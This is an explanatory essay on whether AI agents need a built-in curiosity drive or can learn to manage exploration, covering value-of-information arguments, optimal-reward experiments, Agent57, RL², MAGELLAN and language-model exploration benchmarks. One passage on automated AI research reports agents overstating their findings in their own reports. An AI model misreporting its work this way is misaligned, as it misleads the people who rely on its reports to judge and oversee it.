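The value of information, which Agrawal and colleagues approximated with a count in their model of boredom, can be calculated exactly for two levers. If someone told the agent before its first pull which kind of lever it had, its expected total would be 1.4N, so with ten pulls the information is worth 4 points. Finding out by pulling wastes a pull four times in five, which loses 0.8 points on average and leaves a gain of 3.2.

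This calculation doesn't reward novelty. If the unknown lever gave a reward of either 0.9 or 0, the agent would never pull it, because neither result would change what it did next. It would ignore a screen of coin flips for the same reason, so it has no noisy-TV problem. It also needs no decay schedule, since it explores at the start and has no reason to explore in its last two pulls.

### Doing what curiosity does

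*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that an AI can explore well without a drive to explore. Soares compares curiosity to self-preservation. A robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it. A capable robot can therefore work out from its goal that it should avoid walking in front of trucks, without any survival instinct. Similarly, Soares expects a capable AI to notice what surprises it and keep investigating until it has an explanation it can use. People infer from this that the AI will care about discovery for its own sake, and so will share at least one human value. Soares calls this inference invalid and suspects that its conclusion is false, though he doesn't rule out that an AI might develop something like a human drive.

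Yudkowsky and Soares take the argument further in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a mind doesn't need to delight in discovery to explore, because it can investigate when it expects the information to be useful. They think a superintelligence would most likely explore this way, since it wouldn't waste effort on useless puzzles. They grant that a superintelligence without this delight would do well to add it if the only alternative were never to investigate anything.

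A mind that explores well without a drive to explore would have no reason to give itself one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding the drive to taking a pill that makes people love opening car doors. People already open car doors when they want to get in, and someone who enjoyed it for its own sake might keep opening and closing the door. Similarly, a chess player who is fond of pawns will probably protect them less wisely than one who just wants to win.

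They also expect that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might choose to replace it with a more efficient calculation, which is close to what Byrnes proposes, but only if the AI doesn't prefer to explore in the old way. They acknowledge that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own instincts and desires about information. If an early drive left an AI wanting discovery for its own sake, it might refuse to switch to the calculation because it would lose something it cared about.

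### Kittens and robot cats

In a long comment under Soares's post, someone who appears to be the essayist Gwern Branwen discusses why animals are curious. The commenter says curiosity helps an animal only under certain conditions. The world must contain surprises that evolution couldn't prepare the animal for, but not so many that nothing it learns stays useful. The animal must be able to remember its discoveries and act on them, and it must live long enough for their benefits to make up for what it lost by exploring.

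Machines can avoid some of these conditions. A kitten has to learn to pounce by playing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it, but a robot cat can start with the weights of a trained one and then only has to adjust to its own body. A network trained on enough varied simulated bodies can do this in seconds. Robots in a fleet can pool their experience. Machines can also learn from recordings of people, including vast amounts of footage of reckless stunts. The commenter thinks humans may have explored so much that an AI hardly needs to explore for itself.

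If that isn't enough, the commenter suggests moving exploration from the individual robot to the fleet. Each robot draws one hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acts as if it were certainly true. If 100 robots faced the two levers, about 20 would pull the unknown one with complete conviction and 80 would ignore it. They would then share the results. No robot would be curious, but the fleet would have explored. (In this case the method is wasteful, because one robot's pull would have told the others everything. Its advantage is that nobody has to calculate what the information is worth.)

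Pooling reduces how much each robot has to explore, but it makes each discovery more valuable. A lone agent with two pulls gains nothing on average by testing the unknown lever. If 100 robots have two pulls each, a single test loses 0.4 points on average and has a one-in-five chance of raising the fleet's score in the next round by 200 points, for an expected gain of 40. A fleet therefore has more reason to explore than a single animal does. Copied weights and human recordings help only with what some robot or person has already tried. The commenter is right that random actions work surprisingly well in many games, but they did poorly in Montezuma's Revenge.

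### Getting there

Another commenter under the same post expects powerful AI to have curiosity drives unless developers make a big effort to leave them out. The commenter concedes that a superintelligence could plan its exploration, "but how do you get there?" The agent must first learn enough about the world to plan, and a curiosity drive lets it improve its models and abilities through free play.

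The agent with the levers avoided this problem because it knew the possible payments and their odds. An agent at the start of training knows neither. Suppose it estimates the chance of a good lever at 0.05 when it is really 0.2. It would then calculate that trying the lever is worthwhile only with ten or more pulls left. With fewer, it leaves the lever alone and never collects the evidence that would correct its estimate. A large enough novelty bonus would make it pull the lever regardless of that estimate.

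Soares's argument doesn't address this objection, because it is about what a capable mind needs, not how to produce one. Byrnes accepts the objection and keeps the drive for early training. The objection may apply only partly to large language models, because of what they have already learned from human text.

Even an agent with good estimates may be unable to do the calculation. If it faces ten unknown levers, and each can be untried, found good or found bad, it has to plan for 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible states of knowledge. With twenty levers, there are about 3.5 billion. Shortcuts exist when the levers are independent, but in most worlds one discovery affects what the agent should expect elsewhere.

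In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, an agent can estimate the value of information through many kinds of reasoning, including rough rules refined by experience, without calculating it exactly. A rule such as "try what you have tried least" would make an agent behave much as a novelty drive would. But when the rule conflicts with the goal, an agent that uses it as an estimate can overrule it if it has better information, while an agent rewarded for novelty gives up reward by choosing the less novel option.

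Some discoveries also have uses that nobody could have foreseen. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of someone who digs up an odd patch of dirt out of curiosity and finds buried treasure, which no list of possible benefits would have included. They reply that people's sense of what is worth investigating evolved from what proved useful in the past. People rush to check a strange squawk in the bathroom, may glance at a discoloured patch of ground, and never wonder whether their hand is still attached to their wrist. A different mind could form the general concept of information that is useful for non-obvious reasons, and learn where it tends to be found.

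Suppose one odd patch in 200 has hidden something worth 100 points. Digging is then worth 0.5 points on average, and the agent should dig whenever digging takes less than 0.5 points of effort, even with no idea what it will find. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a superintelligence could revise such estimates much faster than evolution can. The story that Thor throws lightning bolts long satisfied human curiosity, while students often lack curiosity about the far more useful mathematics of lightning.

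This is a good answer for kinds of surprise that have been investigated before. For a kind that nobody has investigated, the agent has to guess, and if its guess is too low, it may never find out, as with the lever.

The value of information also depends on having a goal. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks how an agent could choose its own goals, and proposes that it pursue those where it will do better than it expects:

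U = V − V̂

V is the reward the agent can expect from pursuing a goal, and V̂ is its current estimate of that reward. A goal worth 10 that the agent rates at 4 has an attraction of 6, which falls to zero as the estimate becomes accurate. The agent then moves on to another goal. Gershman sees something similar in children's play. In one experiment, most four- and five-year-olds who were told to fetch a pencil took one within easy reach, while those invited to make a game of it tended to jump for a higher one. Under this proposal, the drive lasts as long as there are goals the agent hasn't mastered, even though the attraction of each goal fades. Gershman hasn't yet turned the proposal into a practical algorithm.

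### The chess queen

In another online discussion, Byrnes defended the idea of switching curiosity off. He argued that an AI trying to rescue someone from a burning house would consider every option because it wanted the person to live, not because it was curious.

Another participant objected that situations change and small details matter, so an AI without curiosity might overlook a fire hose or fail to notice that the floor was getting hot. Byrnes replied with an imaginary argument about chess. Person A says a chess program needs an innate drive to protect its queen. Person B says it can learn from experience, or by thinking ahead, when losing the queen is bad. Person A insists that when the situation changes, the program won't be motivated enough to protect it. Byrnes considers Person B obviously right, because AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself,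 plays well without such a drive. He added that if an AI were so slow to update its decisions that people could see the problem, the AI would see it too and could correct it, provided it was smart and self-aware enough.

The analogy answers the objection that only a fixed drive can cope with changing situations, but it works less well for exploration. AlphaZero could learn when to protect its queen because neglecting it loses games, whereas an agent that doesn't explore may never find out what it missed. AlphaZero also didn't have to learn to explore, because its designers built exploration in. Its search gives extra weight to moves it has examined less often, and during training it adds random noise to its preferences among moves.

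Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, uses the queen to argue nearly the opposite. A chess program rewarded only for winning gets very little feedback, so a designer who cares only about winning might do well to also reward it for capturing the opponent's queen. The two examples are compatible if the usefulness of a built-in motive depends on what the program can already do.

### Rewards for limited agents

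That idea has a formal theory. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separate the score by which a designer, or evolution, judges an agent from the reward the agent learns from. The optimal reward is whichever one leads to the highest expected score:

R* = arg max E[score of the agent when it learns from R]

Here "arg max" means the choice of R that makes the expression largest. The agent's reward may differ from the designer's score, and finding the best reward for the agent is called the optimal reward problem.

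Singh and colleagues searched for optimal rewards by brute force. In one experiment, the agent lived in a small grid with two boxes and scored a point for each meal. To get a meal, it had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food for the first 10,000. Of about 54,000 candidate rewards, the best gave the agent −0.05 for an ordinary hungry step but only −0.01 when it was hungry and a box was half open, so opening a box was worthwhile even when the box was empty. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes before food appeared, while agents whose reward depended only on whether they had eaten had to start learning once it did.

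The agent could not have learned from its own experience that opening boxes would become useful. The search could favour a reward for opening them because it evaluated whole lifetimes, including the half with food. Through that reward, the agent benefited from information it could not have gathered itself. An agent that knew food was coming could have practised opening boxes in order to get it.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that internal rewards help because they make up for an agent's limits. They simulated a bird that hunts for a worm at the end of one of three short corridors. Each time the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and from the worst position it needs to plan eight steps to foresee a meal. If it plans only three steps ahead and the worm is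 farther away, every move looks equally good and it wanders at random.

Sorg and colleagues gave the bird a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The bonus is 0 for an immediate repeat, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. For each planning depth, they searched for the best weights on the bonus and on eating. The bonus made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan, since such a bird can't use any reward. It also made no difference to one that planned eight or more steps ahead. At depths in between, it helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further.

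In a second experiment, there was no limit on how far ahead the bird could plan, but it couldn't see the worm until reaching it, and most versions of the bird couldn't remember where they had already looked.

| Bird | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Rewarded for eating | 0.009 |
| Rewarded for eating, with the bonus | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 115.3 |

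The bird rewarded only for eating kept searching the same places and did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward gave almost seven times as much weight to the bonus as to eating. But a bird with no bonus that could keep track of where it had looked, and plan accordingly, ate about 50% more worms than the bird with this reward. This is good evidence that better thinking can replace a drive, and also evidence for keeping the drive as long as the agent's thinking is limited. The worms keep moving, and Sorg and colleagues conclude that it is best for some limited agents never to stop exploring.

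In a third world, the bird had a different limit and needed a different drive. It had to get past a dark room whose two squares it couldn't tell apart, so its model of the room stayed wrong however often it visited. The best reward strongly penalised visits to places where the model kept failing and added a small bonus for unfamiliar actions. The bonus shrank with experience, but the penalty lasted as long as the model kept failing. The bird learned to take the longer route around the room and ate 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 13.8 when rewarded only for eating. Sorg likens this motive to anxiety. An agent that sought out prediction error would instead have headed for the dark room.

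### What the theory proves about fading

These experiments are simulations in tiny worlds, but some simpler results are general. Sorg points out that an agent given the optimal reward can't do worse than one given the designer's own score, provided that score is among the candidate rewards. An unlimited agent gains nothing from a different reward, because it already does as well as possible with the designer's score. Sorg and colleagues stated this as a conjecture in 2010, but in Sorg's dissertation it follows from the definition of an unlimited agent.

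To avoid calculating the value of information, Sorg uses a planner that treats the world as the average of the worlds the agent considers possible. This planner would treat the unknown lever as worth 0.6 and never pull it. Sorg therefore adds a bonus based on the variance of the agent's beliefs, which measures how uncertain they are. For the lever, the variance is 1.44. If the bonus were half of that, the lever would seem worth 1.32, and the agent would pull it. One pull reveals what the lever is worth, so the variance and the bonus both fall to zero. Sorg proves that an agent with a suitably scaled bonus explores efficiently, with a limit on how much experience it needs.

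This bonus is an easily computed but imperfect substitute for the value of information, and it fades as the agent learns. With only one pull left, an agent using it would still choose the unknown lever, giving up 0.4 points on average.

The best reward can also depend on the agent's lifespan. In another of Sorg's simulations, an agent could eat worms, worth 0.04 points each, or learn the harder skill of using them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 point each. For lifetimes of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward made worms attractive and penalised eating fish, because the agent had too little time to profit from learning to fish. From 26,000 steps onward, the best reward made fish attractive and penalised eating worms. Each lifetime had its own fixed reward, so this doesn't show that a reward should change during a single life.

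The same is true of the experiment on planning depth, which comes closest to supporting Byrnes. The benefit of the bonus disappeared as the limit on depth eased, but each depth was tested with a separate bird that had its own tuned reward, so the experiment didn't show what happens when the drive is reduced as one bird gets better at planning. The benefit was also zero for the least capable bird and peaked at intermediate depths, whereas a simple picture of childhood would predict that the least capable bird benefits most.

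Whether an agent counts as limited also depends on its world. For example, eight steps of planning are enough for a grid of nine squares. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that in practice all agents are limited in computation, in data or in how they represent the world. People also tend to give more capable agents harder problems. The theory therefore supports adjusting the drive as an agent's limits change, but removing it completely only if the agent is no longer limited in its world. Sorg and colleagues' bird did not need its bonus because the designers gave it a way to keep track of where it had looked. Byrnes expects an AI to learn abilities like this.

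## Can an agent learn to manage its own exploration?

Byrnes's proposal depends on a skill the agent has to acquire. In *Position*, a paper on self-improving AI agents, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) divide this skill into three parts. The agent needs to know its own abilities, what different tasks demand and which ways of learning work. It has to plan what to learn next and how. It also has to evaluate the result by tracking its progress and judging whether the plan was good.

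One example is an athlete who takes up a new sport. She knows that she has endurance but lacks agility, so she plans drills that go from simple to complex. She tracks how many of her passes succeed, and when practising alone stops helping, she looks for a coach. Boredom might also have made her stop practising at about that point, but it would not have led her to a coach in particular.

Liu and van der Schaar call this control "intrinsic" when the agent exercises it and "extrinsic" when a fixed, human-designed mechanism does. "Intrinsic" has a different meaning in "intrinsic reward", so an agent can have one without the other. For example, when a designer writes a decay schedule for a curiosity bonus, the control is extrinsic but the reward is intrinsic. An agent that decides when to stop exploring in order to score more points is using intrinsic control to pursue an extrinsic reward.

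Liu and van der Schaar argue that fixed mechanisms fail when the agent meets a new kind of task or becomes too capable for them. One of their examples is Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft. Voyager keeps track of its skills and picks its next task by weighing exploration against what it is ready to learn. It did better than agents following designers' plans, including a curriculum written by an expert. But its procedure for learning each skill never changes, and they find that few systems, if any, revise how they learn.

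### Choosing how curious to be

An agent can learn how much curiosity to use without learning anything else about exploration. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes the first agent of its kind to beat the standard human score on all 57 games of an Atari benchmark. The agent's curiosity bonus depends on how new a screen is within the current episode, multiplied by a number between 1 and 5 that reflects how new the screen is over the agent's whole life. The multiplier never drops below 1, so the bonus doesn't fade away over training and has to be reduced some other way.

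Badia and colleagues gave this job to a "meta-controller". The agent has 32 settings, each of which pairs a weight on the bonus with a discount, and it learns a separate policy for each. At the start of every episode, the controller picks the setting the agent will use. The controller's reward is the agent's score, without the bonus. During training, it picks at random half the time and otherwise favours settings that have scored well over the last 160 episodes, with some extra credit for those it has seldom tried. It ignores older episodes because the agent keeps changing.

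Comparisons with related agents give some idea of what the controller adds.

| Agent | Curiosity bonus | Controller | Games above the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | No | No | 52 |
| Never Give Up | Yes | No, each episode uses a random setting | 51 |
| R2D2 with controller | No | Chooses the discount | 54 |
| Agent57 | Yes | Chooses the weight and the discount | 57 |

Without a controller, the bonus did not increase the number of games in which the agent beat the human benchmark, much like the constant bonus in Chen and colleagues' tests. The controller helped even an agent with no bonus, because some games require looking much further ahead than others. The increase from 54 games to 57 is harder to interpret because Agent57 also uses separate networks for the two kinds of reward and trains on longer stretches of play, and both changes improved its scores on the hardest games.

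The controller's choices are the more interesting result for Byrnes's proposal, because the controller was choosing only to maximize points and nobody instructed it to reduce curiosity over time. It often did so anyway. In Gravitar, Crazy Climber, Beam Rider and James Bond, the best setting moved from exploratory to exploitative as training went on, though in Hero a strong bonus generally remained the best choice.

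This controller learns only which of 32 preset options currently scores best, and it starts afresh in each game. It also needs a lot of training data. Agent57 took 78 billion frames to pass the human score in Skiing, the last game in which it did so. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor that builds on the same design.

### Learning the drive itself

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, had a program learn the intrinsic reward instead of choosing among preset ones. They took up the optimal reward problem, which Singh and colleagues had solved by brute force in tiny worlds, and replaced the search with gradual adjustment. Their method works over many simulated lifetimes:

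1. A new agent with a random policy receives a new task.
2. The agent trains for many episodes on the learned reward alone and never trains on the extrinsic reward directly.
3. The program works out how small changes to the learned reward would have changed the agent's training, and adjusts it to increase the extrinsic reward over the whole lifetime.

The agent's policy disappears at the end of each lifetime, and only the reward function carries over. This function is a neural network that takes the agent's entire history as input, so it can reward the same action differently early and late in a lifetime.

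In one test, a lifetime consisted of 200 episodes in a set of rooms with an invisible goal, which stayed in the same place throughout that lifetime. The learned reward came to favour places the agent hadn't visited and, once the agent had found the goal, going straight back to it. Two hand-made curiosity bonuses, one based on visit counts and one on prediction error, also encouraged exploration, but they kept doing so after the agent had found the goal, which made it slower to exploit the discovery.

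In a second test, the learned reward encouraged agents to explore only what was worth knowing. Three objects had values that stayed fixed within each lifetime, drawn evenly from −1 to 1 for A, from −0.5 to 0 for B and from 0 to 0.5 for C. An agent that always takes C gets 0.25 per episode on average. Trying A once gives up that 0.25, since A averages zero, but an agent that knows the values of both A and C can then take the better one every time, for an average of about 0.40. Trying A is therefore worthwhile if at least two episodes remain afterward. The learned reward led agents to try A and C in the first two episodes and then return to the better one. It discouraged B throughout, even though B's exact value was also unknown, because B could never be the best choice.

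The program also developed something like boredom. In a third test, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the behaviour that was still working, and the agent's choices became more random. The agent then adapted to the swap faster than agents with other rewards. Nobody designed the reward to fall for familiar successes; it came to do so because, in these lifetimes, those successes stopped working at predictable times.

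The learned reward clearly beat the count-based bonus, but it had been trained over many earlier lifetimes, while each agent with a hand-made bonus started with no experience. The experiments show that curiosity and boredom can emerge from training on extrinsic reward, but not how much of the learned reward's advantage came from experience with similar tasks. The agent also had no control over its exploration, which stopped when the learned reward no longer encouraged it.

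### Exploration inside the policy

An agent can also learn to explore without intrinsic reward. In Duan, Schulman and colleagues' *RL²* (2016), the agent is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. At each step, it receives its latest observation, action and reward, and a signal if the episode has ended. It keeps its internal state across several episodes in one world, and the state resets before the agent moves to a new world.

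An ordinary learning algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes in a world. The agent gets no reward for novelty, but if it finds a prize in the first episode, it can go straight to it in the second. Training therefore favours policies that look around early and remember what they find. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the need to explore as implicit in the objective. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts to each new world only through its internal state.

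Duan and colleagues tested RL² on sets of levers, each of which paid 1 point with its own hidden probability, and on random worlds with ten states and five actions. The table compares RL² with a method that always picks the option that looks best so far and with methods that add a bonus for options the agent has seldom tried. For the levers, this bonus is a weighted version of the formula from Agrawal and colleagues' model of boredom.

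| Task | No exploration | Exploration bonus | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 levers, 100 pulls | 74.8 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| 50 levers, 100 pulls | 78.0 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| 50 levers, 500 pulls | 402.8 | 457.6 | 438.9 |
| Random worlds, 10 episodes | 134.8 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Random worlds, 100 episodes | 1,578.5 | 1,935.1 | 1,913.7 |

The learned policy beat the bonus over short periods but lost to it over longer ones. Duan and colleagues suggest that ten episodes are too few to learn a random world well, so it is better to start exploiting early, and RL² learned to do this. Over longer periods, the training became harder. They confirmed this for the levers by training the same network to imitate the Gittins index, a near-optimal strategy that scored 463.7 with 50 levers and 500 pulls. The network matched it, so it was capable of carrying out an exploration strategy that good, but reinforcement learning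 hadn't found one.

In a harder test, the agent had a first-person view of a maze and two episodes to find a target. It reached the target in more than 99% of small mazes, taking an average of 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second. In mazes larger than those it had trained on, it averaged 180 and 152 steps. Occasionally it forgot where the target was and explored again. Results varied greatly with the network's random initial weights.

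A similar approach works with language models. *LatentGym* (2026) compares models trained on sequences of related games with models trained on single games. In Hangman, training on sequences improved exploration by 20% to 62% and exploitation by 6% to 34%. In a number-guessing game, exploitation improved more than exploration, and in a word puzzle, neither clearly improved more than the other. Training on related games can therefore teach a model to explore better, but how much better depends on the game.

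### Predicting one's own progress

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) predicts how likely an agent is to succeed at a goal and uses changes in this prediction to choose what the agent practises. The prediction is a readable estimate of what the agent is good at, which agents trained with RL² lack.

The agent is a small language model with 248 million parameters, and it acts in a text world called Little-Zoo. It can pick up objects, grow plants with water, feed plants to herbivores and feed herbivores to carnivores. A goal combines an instruction with a set of available objects, and most combinations are impossible, such as growing a lion when there is no water. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, about 20,000 were impossible, 4,000 involved picking something up, and only about 25 involved growing a carnivore. An agent that practises goals at random therefore spends about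 four fifths of its time on impossible ones.

MAGELLAN uses a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's success. The copy reads a goal and estimates the chance of success, C(g), and it trains on the outcomes of recent attempts. The program also keeps older versions of this predictor. The learning progress for a goal is the difference between the current estimate and an older one:

progress = | C_now(g) − C_earlier(g) |

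If the estimate for growing a carrot has risen from 0.3 to 0.5, progress is 0.2. Progress is zero for a mastered goal that stays at 0.95 and for an impossible goal that stays at 0. If the estimate for a once-mastered goal has dropped from 0.9 to 0.6, progress is 0.3, because the formula ignores the sign. The agent then returns to practise what it is forgetting. The program picks a share of its goals at random and the rest in proportion to their progress. The random share falls from 100% to 20% during training and stays there.

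Because the predictor is a language model, practice at growing carrots also changes the estimate for growing lettuce. Simpler methods track each goal separately and have no information about a goal until the agent has tried it. On goals absent from training, MAGELLAN's estimates of the success rate were off by an average of 0.11, compared with 0.53 for one of these simpler methods. MAGELLAN's estimates for carnivores were worse, with an error of 0.30.

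Over 500,000 episodes and eight runs, MAGELLAN was the only method to reach 90% success in every category without help from experts. A method that used expert-defined categories learned faster, so good information about the world helped more here than a better estimate of the agent's own abilities. It was faster mainly because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group, which the agent could quickly dismiss.

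In Liu and van der Schaar's terms, MAGELLAN learns the first part of metacognition, knowledge of its own abilities, but only some of the other two. It doesn't choose the rule that turns progress into a plan, and it can't discover whether practising in proportion to progress works well. It also chooses only from goals its designers supplied.

### Exploring by judgement alone

General-purpose language models could in principle manage their own exploration by reasoning about it. Their training data includes textbooks on the trade-off between exploring and exploiting, and they can describe good strategies, but early models did not apply them reliably. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a choice of five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time. In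 more than 60% of runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on and never went back to it.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried dozens of combinations of prompts and settings, and only one worked well. It gave GPT-4 a hint to explore and a running summary of each button's average reward, and let it reason step by step. With this setup, GPT-4 did about as well as a standard exploration algorithm, but without the summary it failed. The model could choose sensibly when someone else summarized its past results, which is easy for five buttons and much harder for an open-ended task.

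Later models still had trouble searching further after a good early result. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 family models and several others on three kinds of search, each with a fixed number of queries. In one, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve with many moderate hills and one tall, narrow peak. In another, it explores a tree whose worst branches look best at the start. In the third, it sets a list of true-or-false switches, and a high score requires one particular combination, with no sign of progress until every switch in it is right.

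The researchers compared each model with a simple program of a few lines. For the hidden curve, the program spreads the first 80% of its queries across the whole range and places the rest near the best point found so far, which is a simple decay schedule. With 36 queries, it scored 0.94 out of 1, while GPT-5 scored 0.85. On the tree, the simple program again scored 0.94 and GPT-5 scored 0.58. With 60 queries, GPT-5 improved to 0.77 and the simple program reached 0.97.

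GPT-5 was tested without reasoning, but reasoning didn't reliably help its smaller versions. On the hidden curve, GPT-5 mini scored 0.85 without reasoning and 0.61 with it. JafariRaviz and colleagues designed the tasks to penalize early commitment, so ordinary tasks may be easier. They also found that dividing the queries among several independent attempts improved the results, although they prove that this can't help a searcher that already uses its queries optimally. The models relied on the researchers to restart them, which is the kind of decision that boredom or metacognitive control should supply.

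*Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 in text worlds that involve housework, science experiments and crafting, and reports similar weaknesses. Training that explicitly encouraged smaller models to explore made them better at their tasks, especially when they explored before acting.

Other recent methods also encourage exploration during training. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for producing sets of answers that are accurate as a group and use varied strategies. The trained models kept more variety and were more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) rewards length, because a model can't consider many possibilities in a short answer and is very unlikely to write a long one by chance. If a model has a 1% chance of stopping at each step, it will get through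 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. In all three cases, researchers improved exploration by adding an incentive for it rather than relying on the model's judgement alone.

The most demanding test is to let an agent direct its own research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. They could spend thousands of dollars on computing for their experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, achieving 15% of the human method's improvement, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents also evaluated their own work poorly, overstating their findings in their reports.

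*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two further cases, in which agents worked for six days on the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These experiments don't isolate exploration. An agent might fail because it stopped looking too soon, had no good ideas or misread its own results.

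These results may also go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that models were getting better at the kinds of work involved in AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure. GPT-5's tendency to settle too early may not persist in its successors. But the results do show that even detailed knowledge about exploration didn't automatically make a model explore well.

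### The cost of learning to explore

None of these experiments compares a drive with learned control using the same amount of computation for each. Zheng and colleagues came closest, testing hand-made curiosity bonuses, a learned reward and RL² in the same small worlds. RL² did better than the learned reward, mainly because its agents started each lifetime already knowing how to move around. But when the researchers reversed the movement controls, RL² did badly, while new agents could still learn from the learned reward, because it depends on where the agent goes rather than which button it presses. The curiosity bonuses had no training on earlier worlds, so their lower scores don't show what they could have achieved with the same total computation.

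Learning to explore can take far more training than using an exploration bonus. In the random worlds, RL² beat the exploration bonus by 6 points over ten episodes, or 100 steps. To do so, it trained for up to 10,000 rounds of 250,000 steps each, a total of 2.5 billion steps, or enough for 25 million tests of that length. The exploration bonus needed only some tuning. Learned control could still be the better choice for an agent that will face millions of similar worlds, or if a developer trains it once and copies it. For an agent that will face only a few, a bonus is probably the better choice because it needs so little training.

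A fair comparison would give both methods the same total budget, including earlier training, and test them on the same new tasks. The agent with the drive should be allowed to use its budget to practise in similar worlds. Otherwise, the experiment would mostly measure the value of practice.

### Has the drive gone, or only moved?

Many of these systems still contain a drive, although the agent's policy may no longer receive a bonus from it. In MAGELLAN, the policy is rewarded only for reaching the current goal, so the weight β on its intrinsic reward is zero from the start. The drive is instead in the program that chooses the goals, which bases 80% of its choices on learning progress by the end of training. That program would have the agent practise growing carrots as long as the agent was improving at it, even if nobody needed carrots.

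Agent57 has the same feature in a weaker form. Its controller optimizes only for points, but it does so by choosing among preset curiosity levels, and it uses a count bonus to explore them. Voyager's choice of tasks also depends on exploration and on what it can learn next. Liu and van der Schaar themselves describe such agents as drawing on curiosity and learnability, and present this as a sign of growing autonomy.

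Gershman gives a reason to expect something like a drive in any agent that chooses its own goals. If such an agent only maximized its reward for reaching goals, it would keep choosing the nearest reachable one. Under his proposal, goals lose their appeal as the agent masters them, much as they do when an agent is rewarded for learning progress. An agent with a fixed task doesn't have this problem, because the task's score already determines which discoveries matter.

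RL² is the clearest case of exploration without a drive, since nothing in its reward depends on novelty, surprise or progress. Its agents also had no early phase of training driven by curiosity. They learned to explore by choosing actions partly at random and finding rewards by chance, which was possible in small mazes and in tasks with a few levers. In a world like Montezuma's Revenge, they would rarely have found the first reward this way. The result supports the claim that learned control can replace a drive, but only in worlds where the agent had little need of one.

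Elmoznino and colleagues did nearly the opposite, training policies on intrinsic rewards alone, across many environments and with no task. After training, such a policy can explore a new environment without anyone computing an intrinsic reward. The drive has faded to zero in the sense Byrnes intended, and the skill of exploring remains. But the policy was trained only to collect information, so it had no chance to learn when information is no longer worth having.

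That suggests a way to tell whether an agent has replaced the drive or only moved it elsewhere. An agent that explores as a means to its goal should stop when nothing left to learn would help, even if plenty of novelty remains. Zheng and colleagues' agents stopped after finding the hidden goal, while those with ordinary curiosity kept exploring. The RL² agents usually stopped too, and their lapses in the mazes look more like forgetting than curiosity about new corridors. MAGELLAN's goal-chooser cannot stop for this reason because it responds only to learning progress.

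Some of this is consistent with Byrnes's proposal. He expects an AI to learn strategies that do what boredom does, so a learned strategy that looks like curiosity would not count against the proposal. But if designers always had to build learning progress into the level that manages exploration, the drive would be permanent, which would count against it. All the systems that chose their own goals relied on something like built-in learning progress, and the only system that didn't was given its goals.

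Liu and van der Schaar propose a broader version of the same hypothesis. From three case studies, they conclude that agents with more control over their own learning seem to make more sustained progress and gain more varied abilities. They acknowledge that confirming this will take "rigorous, systematic studies", since the three systems differ in many ways besides how much control the agent has. They also warn that an agent left entirely to itself could get stuck in loops where it stops improving. For a direct test, they suggest measuring how efficiently agents learn an unfamiliar task, or testing separate abilities, such as judging how difficult a task will be.

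## Which leaves an agent more flexible, a built-in drive or learned control?

Byrnes expects learned control to be more flexible than the boredom it replaces. Flexibility can mean finding another way when the usual one stops working, handling tasks that training never covered, or staying with work that is useful but uninteresting. An agent can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, a courier who improvises well when a bridge closes may be bad at checking two hundred addresses against a list.

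### Keeping other answers available

An agent can switch to another method only if it still has one. Reinforcement learning tends to remove alternatives because it makes rewarded behavior more likely and other behavior less likely. Researchers measure this loss in language models with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct.

Suppose a base model, before any reinforcement learning, solves an easy problem on 30% of its attempts and a hard one on 1%. After training on correct answers, it solves the easy problem 90% of the time but never solves the hard one. Its average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 512 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve both, since its chance of missing the hard one every time is 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.6%. The trained model still solves only the easy one, so its pass@512 is 50%.

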